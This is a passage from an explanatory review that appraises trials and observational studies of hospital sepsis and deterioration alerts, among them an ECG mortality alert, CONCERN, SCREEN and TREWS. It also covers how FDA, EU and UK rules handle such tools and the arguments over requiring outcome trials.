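The model in the Taiwanese trial used a patient's ECG to rank their risk of death against a reference population. If the risk was in the top 5%, the physician received a report and a warning message. About 10% of patients in the emergency department and on the wards scored that high, because hospital patients are sicker than the reference population. The paper's abstract mentions no set treatment, so physicians seem to have decided how to respond.

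Thirty-nine physicians took part in the trial. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, does not list it as a cluster trial, which suggests that the researchers randomised patients and that each physician treated patients from both arms. If so, contamination between the arms may have made the benefit look smaller.

The death rate was 0.7 percentage points lower with the alert, or one fewer death for every 143 patients. If the arms were equal in size, about 287 patients died with the alert and 343 without it. The confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 30% relative reduction, or from one death prevented per 2,300 patients to one per 78.

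The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This supports the result, because physicians were warned only about these patients. A 31% reduction in this group would also explain the whole difference between the arms if high-risk patients accounted for about half of the control arm's deaths, which is plausible for the tenth of patients at highest risk.

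One secondary result is harder to believe. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% in the alert arm and 2.4% in the control arm died of heart disease (hazard ratio 0.07, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56). With roughly 800 such patients in each arm, that is about 2 deaths compared with 19. A warning message is unlikely to prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths, so chance has probably exaggerated the effect. The confidence interval is also consistent with a much smaller effect.

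Flagged patients in the alert arm received more intensive care, which is the most likely reason fewer patients died. In the control arm, a high score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, so the model seems to measure how ill a patient is in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alert reduced deaths.

The ECG alert, RISKINDEX and the REVEAL-HF display all gave doctors a risk of death without naming a treatment, so it is unclear why only the ECG alert worked. One possible reason is that it warned doctors about the few patients at highest risk, while RISKINDEX gave a score for every patient after doctors had already made a plan.

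Thirteen of the researchers may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm, according to the paper's declaration of interests. Their financial interest could hardly have affected who died, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.99, so an independent trial needs to confirm the result.

### CONCERN and what nurses already know

CONCERN predicts patients' deterioration from nurses' behavior. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times, and the patient's record shows this pattern. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how the model turns the pattern into a risk score that updates every hour and that the whole team can see.

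This resembles the label leakage that inflated the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model, which used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. An alert based on those orders tells the doctor nothing new, but a doctor may not know that a nurse is worried. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper on how the model works, notes that other staff rarely look at the concerns nurses write in the record. The score could therefore help patients by alerting other staff to a nurse's concern.

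The researchers randomised 74 hospital units and followed them for a year. Staff chose how to respond to the score. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

If the two arms were the same size, about 165 patients died with the score and 285 without it. Preventing more than a third of all deaths is a lot to expect from a display that requires no particular treatment. With 74 units, differences between the units in each arm could explain some of the gap. Columbia's figure of "over 35%" is smaller than the 42% difference in the raw rates, possibly because adjustment removed some of this imbalance. The true reduction could be well below a third and still be worthwhile.

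Patients on units that used the score were about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unexpected transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the tool should reduce. Since deaths fell, the extra transfers probably reflect earlier rescue. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CONCERN as an example of why researchers shouldn't treat every transfer as a bad outcome. That is reasonable, but earlier rescue would be a more convincing explanation if the trial's researchers had predicted the increase.

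The transfers also mean a hospital with no spare intensive care beds might not get the same benefit. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

A correction the journal published in 2026 reduced another of the trial's results, the effect on length of stay. Columbia had announced that the score shortened the average stay by more than half a day. Yin and colleagues, who cite the correction, give the effect as a 4% shorter stay, which would equal half a day only if patients stayed more than 12 days on average. They still describe a lower adjusted risk of death.

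### SCREEN and the adjustment for time

SCREEN's alert uses qSOFA, a bedside score, and does not use AI. The score gives one point each for fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute), low systolic blood pressure (100 mm Hg or less) and an altered mental state. When a patient had at least two of these within 12 hours, the software alerted the nurse and doctor. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff were trained on the alerts and were expected to acknowledge and document each one. The software then guided them through a bedside assessment and suggested actions such as a lactate test, blood cultures, fluids, antibiotics or a call for more help.

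Arabi and colleagues ran their trial, introduced earlier, between October 2019 and July 2021. In this stepped-wedge trial, five wards at a time switched from a silent alert to a visible one, in random order. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that across the 43 wards in the final analysis, 937 of 29,442 patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening, compared with 961 of 30,613 without it.

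Raw mortality was 3.18% with screening and 3.14% without it, which shows no benefit. The adjusted relative risk of 0.85 implies that about 1,100 of the screened patients would have died without the alert, 165 more than did. The trial's published estimate of one death prevented for every 206 patients screened gives a total of about 143 deaths prevented. Both totals depend on a statistical model's estimate of how many screened patients would have died without screening.

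The adjustment matters because rising mortality can hide a benefit in a stepped-wedge trial, and falling mortality can make a useless tool look helpful. In a hypothetical trial with two groups of wards, each group admits 10,000 patients per period, and screening prevents 15% of deaths. Without screening, mortality would rise from 3.0% in the first period to 3.4% in the second and 3.8% in the third.

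| Period | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 deaths, no screening | 300 deaths, no screening |
| 2 | 289 deaths, screening | 340 deaths, no screening |
| 3 | 323 deaths, screening | 323 deaths, screening |

In total, 935 of 30,000 patients die with screening and 940 of 30,000 without it, so mortality is 3.1% in both groups. This comparison does not show the benefit because two thirds of the unscreened patients come from the first period, when the risk is lowest, and two thirds of the screened patients come from the third, when it is highest. The comparison is fair in the second period, when only one of the groups has the alert, and there 289 patients die with screening and 340 without it, a relative risk of 0.85.

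No ward had visible alerts in the first of SCREEN's ten periods and every ward had them in the last, so only the middle eight allow direct comparisons within a period. The adjusted result can be right only if the screened patients had an underlying risk of about 3.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others.

There is some evidence that they did. More of the screened patients had COVID-19 (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and weakened immune systems (22.7% compared with 15.8%). COVID-19 alone would explain the difference in risk if it raised a patient's chance of dying by about 9 percentage points, which is plausible for patients hospitalized in 2020 and 2021.

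However, fewer of the screened patients triggered an alert (14.6% compared with 17.6%). If they were sicker, more of them should have had the fast breathing, low blood pressure or confusion that qSOFA measures. Staff's responses to alerts can't explain the lower rate, because they come after a patient's first alert. Staff may have recorded vital signs differently once the alerts were visible, and qSOFA may miss some of the illness that makes COVID-19 dangerous. Still, the lower alert rate is a reason to doubt that the screened patients' risk was so much higher.

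The model also assumes that mortality changes over time in the same way on all wards. Suppose that the alert in the example is useless, but a wave of COVID-19 reaches group B's wards in the second period and group A's in the third. The same numbers of deaths could occur, and the model would wrongly estimate that the alert reduced deaths by 15%. In SCREEN, the order was random and there were 43 wards, so such a coincidence would have had to involve many of them. But the epidemic did affect wards differently. Hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers excluded the data from the periods when they were used this way. The confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.93 does not include the uncertainty about whether the model handled the differences between wards correctly.

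Changes in treatment seem too small to explain the benefit. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. New antibiotics were also more common during the stay, at 80.8% compared with 72.2%. Among the 4,299 patients in the visible group, that means about 330 more received prompt fluids and 370 more received new antibiotics. If these treatments prevented 150 deaths, they saved at least one in five of the additional patients who received them, which is probably more than any routine treatment for suspected sepsis could achieve.

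Screening may also have helped by leading staff to watch patients more closely, or to treat sooner those who would have been treated anyway. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, suggests that nurses and doctors may have communicated better after an alert. Staff also acknowledged about 12% of the alerts that were meant to be silent, probably because patients moved between wards, which would make the measured benefit too small. Even so, the true effect seems more likely to be smaller than 15% than larger.

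The trial's other results are mixed:

| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Relative risk 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Emergency call for a possible cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
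| New *Clostridium difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

Readers who accept the adjusted fall in deaths should also take the adjusted harms seriously, because both estimates come from similar models. The odds ratio for kidney support implies that screening led about 200 more patients to start it. Some may have needed it only because they survived long enough, but dialysis also increased after the kidney alerts described in the previous section. The rise in *C. difficile* is expected when patients receive more antibiotics.

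If SCREEN's result is right, an alert based on qSOFA's three bedside observations, combined with an organised response, can save lives without a complex model, even though qSOFA is known to miss many early cases of sepsis. Evidence for the NEWS2 chart is similar but weaker. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, pooled 11 studies and found an odds ratio for death of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). Eight of the 11 were before-and-after studies with no control group, and their results varied widely, so the reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty.

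A better predictive model might save more lives than a rule-based alert such as qSOFA, but Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that compared the two.

### Studies without randomisation

Several well-known studies that report fewer deaths had no randomised comparison. One examined TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes its use at five sites over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters, over 17,000 of which involved sepsis. Patients received treatment nearly two hours earlier on average, and hospital deaths from sepsis were 18% lower. Staff evaluated 89% of the alerts, an unusually high share.

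The mortality figure comes from comparing patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The study therefore did not compare care with TREWS to care without it. Clinicians may also have been slower to confirm an alert when the patient's symptoms were unusual or the department was very busy, either of which could increase the risk of death. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but they could use only what was in the record. The lead researcher, Suchi Saria, also founded Bayesian Health, the company that develops TREWS.

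COMPOSER is a deep-learning sepsis model from the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* compared emergency patients before and after the hospitals switched it on, and reported fewer deaths afterwards. Including a period without the model makes the study more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it. But as in any before-and-after study, other improvements in care or the diagnosis of milder cases could explain some or all of the drop in deaths.

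A 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index has similar weaknesses. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes how RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, introduced the index at 11 hospitals. The system automatically notified the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality was 23.1% before the change and 18.6% afterwards, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.82.

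The raw figures give an odds ratio of 0.76, so adjusting for the patients' risk removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. On the adjusted figure, mortality would have fallen from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. The later patients were therefore measurably less ill, and they may also have been less ill in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The study's selection of patients could add to this problem. It included patients whose score reached the top category, and the score depends on what staff have recorded. If trained staff took vital signs more often, patients with a brief abnormal reading would have been more likely to enter the high-risk group. Many of them would have survived anyway, so mortality in the group would have fallen.

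Staff responded to the alerts. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase. The teams may have treated more patients successfully on the ward, although that would be the opposite of what happened in CONCERN. At about the same time, the hospitals also trained staff, raised awareness of deterioration and added alerts to the record system. The researchers credit the combination of these changes, so switching on the index alone may not produce the same result.

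Gallo and colleagues studied the same index at Stanford with a stronger design, but their estimate of the effect on deaths was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the New Jersey result.

### Pooling the sepsis trials

Pooling trials can reveal a benefit that single trials are too small to detect. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts of any type, with 3,409 patients who had sepsis. The odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). If 20% of patients would die without an alert, the best estimate is that 17.4% would die with one, but the true figure could be from 13.0% to 22.8%.

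In the four trials that measured treatment timing, patients received antibiotics an average of only about five minutes (0.08 hours) earlier with alerts. Even if each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, as the observational studies suggest, five minutes would lower it by only about 0.3%. Faster antibiotics therefore can't explain a 16% fall in the odds of death. Either the alerts helped in some other way, or much of the apparent benefit is due to chance or bias.

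The reviewers found too little evidence to recommend screening for sepsis. Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. SCREEN was much larger, and its relative risk of 0.85 is very close to their estimate, but the two figures measure different things because SCREEN counted deaths among everyone admitted to the wards, most of whom never had sepsis.

Yin and colleagues cover a wider range of warning systems outside intensive care and searched for studies into 2026. In their main analysis, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 for predictive models (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31) and 0.91 for rule-based alerts (0.35 to 2.30). A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Both intervals are compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm, and Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in the results as very low.

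This does not contradict the three large trials, because the main analysis left all of them out. It covered only closely comparable tools and deaths in hospital or within 30 days. Its six trials had 13,716 observations, fewer than the ECG trial alone. One of the six, by Keim-Malpass's group, tested a display of a patient's changing risk. The reviewers rated it at high risk of bias because staff tended to move the patients who seemed sickest into beds where the display was on, which would make the display look harmful even if it helped.

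When the reviewers added SCREEN, the odds ratio for rule-based alerts became 0.86, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.41. SCREEN's own interval was much narrower, but the pooled analysis estimates the average effect of rule-based alerts and assumes that this effect varies between hospitals. With so few trials, the reviewers could not tell how much it varies. A hospital in another country has similar reason to doubt whether SCREEN's result would apply to it.

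### Why counting positive trials misleads

Other reviews count how many trials had a positive result. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 (74%) as positive. This is weaker evidence that AI helps patients than it sounds, because the trials used at least 30 different main measures, including polyps found during colonoscopy, hours of use of a breathing device, scores on a depression questionnaire and deaths. The reviewers judged these too different to combine into an average effect.

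The number of positive trials depends heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose 20 large trials test alerts that get antibiotics to patients half an hour sooner but prevent no deaths. Nearly all will be positive if their main outcome is time to antibiotics, but if it is death, about one will show a significant difference by chance, which could be in either direction.

Counting how many trials found a significant difference can also hide a real benefit. If an alert saves lives but each of 20 small trials has only a 30% chance of detecting this, about 14 will find no significant difference. A reader who counts results would conclude that the alert does not work, while pooling the data on deaths from all 20 trials might show that it does.

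The Hypotension Prediction Index shows that a positive trial can be weak evidence that a tool helps patients. Ceccarelli and colleagues include a Dutch trial of 68 patients in which those treated with the index had much less low blood pressure during surgery, with an average shortfall of 0.10 mm Hg compared with 0.44 in the control group. A later trial of 917 patients by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues measured kidney injury and found no clear benefit.

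One trial in the review tested decision support for pneumonia in 6,848 US patients and reported 38% lower adjusted odds of death within 30 days. The reviewers rated it and 11 other trials at high risk of bias. Simply counting trials gives a trial like this the same weight as a well-conducted one.

Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that prediction tools tend to fail when they interrupt clinicians with an alert or add another risk score, and do better when they are part of the normal workflow. That may be good advice, but the ECG alert and SCREEN both relied on alerts. Their review also lists 15 trials of these tools, but its counts of positive, neutral, mixed and negative results add up to 16.

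The review of cardiovascular AI by Ong and colleagues also provides limited evidence about patient outcomes. Of its 31 trials, 22 (71%) found a significant benefit, but mostly in how care was delivered. All six trials that measured procedure or examination time found that AI reduced it. One of the positive trials measured whether 27 patients took their medication, while a neutral trial of AI stethoscopes with about 1.55 million patients found no increase in new diagnoses of heart failure.

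Only three of the 31 trials had a main outcome that the reviewers considered a hard clinical endpoint: death, a new stroke or similar event, or the return of a heart rhythm disorder. All three reported a benefit, and the ECG alert trial was the only one that measured deaths from any cause. The largest was a Chinese trial with 21,603 stroke patients. Patients at hospitals that used AI decision support had 26% fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease within three months (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93).

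Ong and colleagues pooled this trial with two others in which AI helped doctors interpret scans. Major cardiovascular events were 26% less likely with AI, or about 11 fewer per 1,000 patients. However, the result was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers removed any one of the trials, and they rated the evidence as low certainty.

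## What regulators require, and whether every tool needs a trial

A company can sell a sepsis alert in the US without showing that patients do better when staff use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, mainly checks whether the alert is safe and accurate enough for its stated use. Researchers disagree about whether regulators should also demand outcome trials. Trials would protect patients from useless or harmful tools, but they can take years and cost more than some tools are worth.

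### How a tool reaches US hospitals

An AI tool can reach US hospitals in four main ways.

| Route | Tools that use it | What the company has to show | Proof of better patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | Not required |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with no suitable predecessor | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | Not required if accuracy supports the stated use |
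| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | Depends on what the company claims |
| Exemption | Some decision-support software | Nothing, if the software meets four legal criteria | Not required |

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Only six of the 691 reported a randomised trial. Some 510(k) devices reach the market without clinical testing. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 23% of devices reported none and relied on their similarity to an earlier device.

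Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that this system can pass gaps in evidence from one device to the next. If nobody tested the first device on patient outcomes, a second can still enter the market because it resembles the first, and a third can enter because it resembles the second.

The FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore through its De Novo pathway in April 2024. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a doctor who suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can request the score, which uses up to 22 measurements to give a single result. Its maker, Prenosis, tested it on stored data and blood samples from 746 patients. The AUROC was 0.81, above the target of 0.75. Of the 151 patients with sepsis in the main analysis, 99 already had it when the result came.

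Prenosis also looked at deaths. None of the 232 low-risk patients died in hospital, compared with 6 of the 33 at very high risk. This is evidence that the score predicts death, but not that using it prevents deaths, because the researchers calculated the scores after the patients' hospital stays had ended.

The second product is a continuous alert from Bayesian Health, the company founded by the lead researcher of the TREWS study. The FDA cleared it in April 2026 as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, although Bayesian Health's *510(k) Summary* acknowledges that the two work quite differently.

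| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | All adults in emergency or hospital care, suspected or not |
| Timing | One result per request | Updates within an hour of new data |
| Intensive care | Not validated | Included |
| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Main test | 746 patients at three sites | 7,732 encounters at four hospitals |

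Bayesian Health aimed to show with 95% confidence that both sensitivity and specificity were above 80%. Specificity met the target at 89.5%, but sensitivity did not, at 79.4% (confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). The company relied on the alert's overall performance instead, and the FDA accepted this. Of the 1,895 flags in the study, 221 were correct, so staff would get seven or eight false flags for each correct one.

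Two strengths of the study are that it included consecutive patients and that doctors reviewed every possible sepsis case instead of relying on an automatic label. But a flag counted as correct if it came within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis, so some correct flags may have come after the patient was already ill. The tool's inputs also include medications and requests for specialist advice, which can show that a doctor is already worried.

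Bayesian Health argued that its tool's differences from ImmunoScore raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. That seems to understate the differences. Unlike a test that a doctor has to request, a continuous alert can interrupt staff about patients nobody suspected of having sepsis.

### Which software is exempt

US law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace, and it must work with ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

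Under the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sepsis and deterioration alerts don't qualify for the exemption. A sepsis alarm is ineligible because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. Software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is also ineligible because the FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern, which counts as a signal. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate.

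The urgency of the decision can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules on a product. The FDA does not intend to enforce them on software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, a company could offer a score that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant without FDA review, but not one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate treatment. RISKINDEX is harder to classify because it predicts death within 31 days, but doctors see it while they are treating an emergency patient.

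The FDA makes this distinction partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse when people have little time to think. That is a good reason to regulate urgent alerts, but an accuracy study can't measure how staff behave under pressure. Bayesian Health tested whether users understood its alert, but its summary includes no comparison of care with and without the alert.

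The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software is looser than the 2022 version it replaced. Critics of the earlier version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law did not require and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and corrected it later that month. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that Commissioner Makary wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency did not ask for public comment first. A day after issuing the revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).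 The new decision-support guidance still links to the international regulators' document that has the same name as the withdrawn guidance.

### Europe and the UK

EU law does not require an outcome trial for every risk score either. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a company has to carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. The regulation's definition of benefit includes better health, outcomes related to diagnosis, and improvements in patient management, so a company can argue that a sepsis score is beneficial because it identifies the right patients. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but does not require companies to show that patients do better.

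In the UK, software with a medical purpose is also a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe and performs as intended. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, goes further in its evidence standards framework for digital tools, asking for stronger evidence when a tool has more influence on treatment. The framework is meant to help the health service decide what to buy, and makers don't have to meet it to sell their tools.

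Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed frameworks for medical AI, including those that connect device law to AI law. They concluded that none yet requires prospective, registered trials of patient outcomes across different sites and patient groups. The gap also affects countries with few regulators of their own, which often rely on FDA decisions.

### What payers and hospitals can demand

Insurers can refuse to pay for a tool that a regulator has allowed, but Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that they now cover FDA-cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that the devices help patients. The researchers want Medicare and other insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit. This would work best for tools that are billed separately. Medicare pays a largely fixed amount for most inpatient stays, so a hospital usually buys a sepsis alert from its own budget, and the insurer has no separate fee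 to withhold.

Hospitals therefore have more influence over these alerts than insurers do. Before buying one, a hospital can insist on running it silently on its own patients and on keeping a log of who sees each alert and how they respond. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep AI formularies, like their lists of approved drugs, to check tools against local standards and track how they perform.

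But hospitals don't always have a strong reason to ask whether a tool reduces deaths. US hospitals report how well they follow the steps of sepsis care under SEP-1, so an alert that speeds up tests and antibiotics may be worth buying even if no more patients survive. Few hospitals could run an outcome trial alone anyway, because the trial sizes worked out earlier require dozens of hospitals. Buyers would have to cooperate or ask the company to organise the trial.

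### Three devices in 1,357

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count how many authorised AI devices have evidence about patient outcomes. They listed 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial, 12 had posted results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

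The researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name and manufacturer along with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

This method probably misses some trials. A company writes its summary for the FDA's decision, so the summary is unlikely to mention a trial that a university starts later. The PubMed search might find that trial, but only if the paper uses the product's commercial name. The researchers could not open every summary in full, and they did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They also relied on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, so they could have missed trials registered only in other countries. Because they classified trials by their main outcome, a trial that measured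 deaths as a secondary outcome did not count.

The conclusion that outcome trials are rare is much more certain than the exact figure of three. If the search found only one in ten of the devices with such trials, the true number would still be only 30, or 2.2% of the total.

A device can be "tested on patient outcomes" without improving them. The paper describes the 34 trials as prospective, but its own breakdown classes four as retrospective. The count covers only authorised devices, so it leaves out exempt software and models that hospitals build for themselves. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and three of its 1,059 had a registered trial, so the total is weak evidence about sepsis alerts. The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the researchers could not tell whether the problem is specific to AI or common to medical devices.

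### The case for requiring trials

Supporters of trials argue that hospitals should test alerts like any other intervention because alerts lead to treatment decisions. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare a model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose and in the right patients. They argue that a model helps only as part of an "intervention ensemble", which includes its alert level, the staff's response and the limits on its use. They want researchers to define the whole ensemble and test it against the alternatives. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, since reviews they cite found that two fifths of AI tools tested in trials were no better than standard care.

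Byrne, Domenico and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Patient Outcomes* that, in their experience, the reasons people give for not randomising are often unjustified excuses, which the FDA would never accept for a drug. Members of the group, which is based at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, have helped run a randomised trial there of a model for preventing blood clots in children.

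Another argument for early trials is that adoption is hard to reverse. Once every ward uses an alert, there is no comparison group left. Staff may have stopped making some of their earlier checks, and switching the alert off could feel dangerous even if it never helped. Hundreds of hospitals already run Epic's second sepsis model, so anyone who wants a randomised comparison now has to persuade them to hide a tool they have already bought.

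### The case against requiring them for every tool

The main objection to requiring a trial for every tool is that it would be impractical. If each of the 1,357 devices needed a trial with 2,000 patients, the trials would have to enrol about 2.7 million people. Many trials would need far more than 2,000 patients, especially on ordinary wards, where few patients die. Small companies could rarely pay for trials that large. The requirement would also keep useful tools from patients for years.

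Models also change faster than trials finish. Abulibdeh and colleagues support trials but accept that a version may be obsolete by the time the results of its trial appear. GPT-4o was already obsolete when the Kenyan trial's results appeared.

Results also vary between hospitals. If kidney alerts really do cause harm at some hospitals and not at others, a single trial can't establish their effect everywhere. This is a good reason not to treat one positive trial as permanent proof, but it doesn't justify having no trials. A hospital that doubts another hospital's trial should doubt its accuracy study even more, because accuracy is further removed from what happens to patients.

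Few researchers say that trials of alerts are pointless. Makary argues that the FDA should oversee less software, but his argument does not address how hospitals should test it. Kappen and colleagues, who ran the Utrecht trial, accept less than an outcome trial when resources are short. By contrast, Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, said in a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive that years of research, peer-reviewed validation and use in hospitals had "proved it works at the bedside", and that this is the standard clinical AI should meet. But the evidence of fewer deaths with TREWS came from a non-randomised study.

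### Matching the evidence to the risk

Tools differ so much that one rule for all of them would be wasteful. BoneXpert, one of McCradden and colleagues' examples, estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray. It is meant to help radiologists work faster, so researchers need to check that it is accurate and saves them time, but they don't need to measure its effect on deaths.

IDx-DR is a harder case. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness, and recommends either a specialist's examination or another scan in six months. Before the study behind its approval, the researchers set minimum targets of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. Doctors already have effective treatments for this disease, so finding more of it should save some people's sight. But the study did not test this, as McCradden and colleagues point out. Patients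 who are referred might never see the specialist. A small study of how many attend and get treatment could provide most of the missing evidence without waiting years to count cases of blindness.

Even when a disease has a known treatment, a tool's accuracy isn't always enough to show that it helps patients. McCradden and colleagues give the example of software that helps to find cancers on scans. It can reliably pick out abnormalities, but many are harmless, and patients with harmless ones may get only anxiety and further tests.

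The case for exempting a sepsis alert from a trial is weaker than for either product. The evidence that treating patients a few hours earlier saves lives is uncertain, staff may not respond to the alert, and the antibiotics and fluids can do harm. Requiring an outcome trial is reasonable when the benefit depends on uncertain steps like these and the response carries risks. The FDA's existing risk classes would not separate such tools from the rest. All 691 devices in the benefit-risk analysis were in class II, the middle class, and FDA records list sepsis prediction software there too. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) put another kind of predictive software in the same class.

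### Using a tool while testing it

A health system that plans to install an alert on many wards can test it during the rollout with a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards get the alert in random order. The Saudi hospitals in SCREEN did this. Such a trial can use the records the health system already keeps, and the extra cost is small compared with that of a separate trial, but managers have to agree to the random order before the first ward starts using the alert. A regulator or a large buyer could make such a trial a condition of the first installations.

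Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a version of conditional adoption with three phases. Before clearance, a company would test its model on past data from a varied group of patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of safety and usability with at least 500 patients. After clearance, it would have to run a trial of patient outcomes with at least 2,000 patients across several centres.

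The order is sensible, but 1,000 patients in each arm is too few for many alerts. At 20% mortality, a trial of that size has 80% power only if the alert cuts mortality to about 15%, a reduction of nearly a quarter. If 3% of patients would die without the alert, it would have to prevent about 60% of deaths. The ECG trial and SCREEN reported smaller reductions, of 17% and 15%. The researchers also want these trials to compare groups of patients by age, sex, race and language, which would require even more patients. A fixed minimum could therefore produce a series of inconclusive trials that companies and critics each interpret as they like. Regulators would do better to ask for enough patients to detect the smallest worthwhile benefit.

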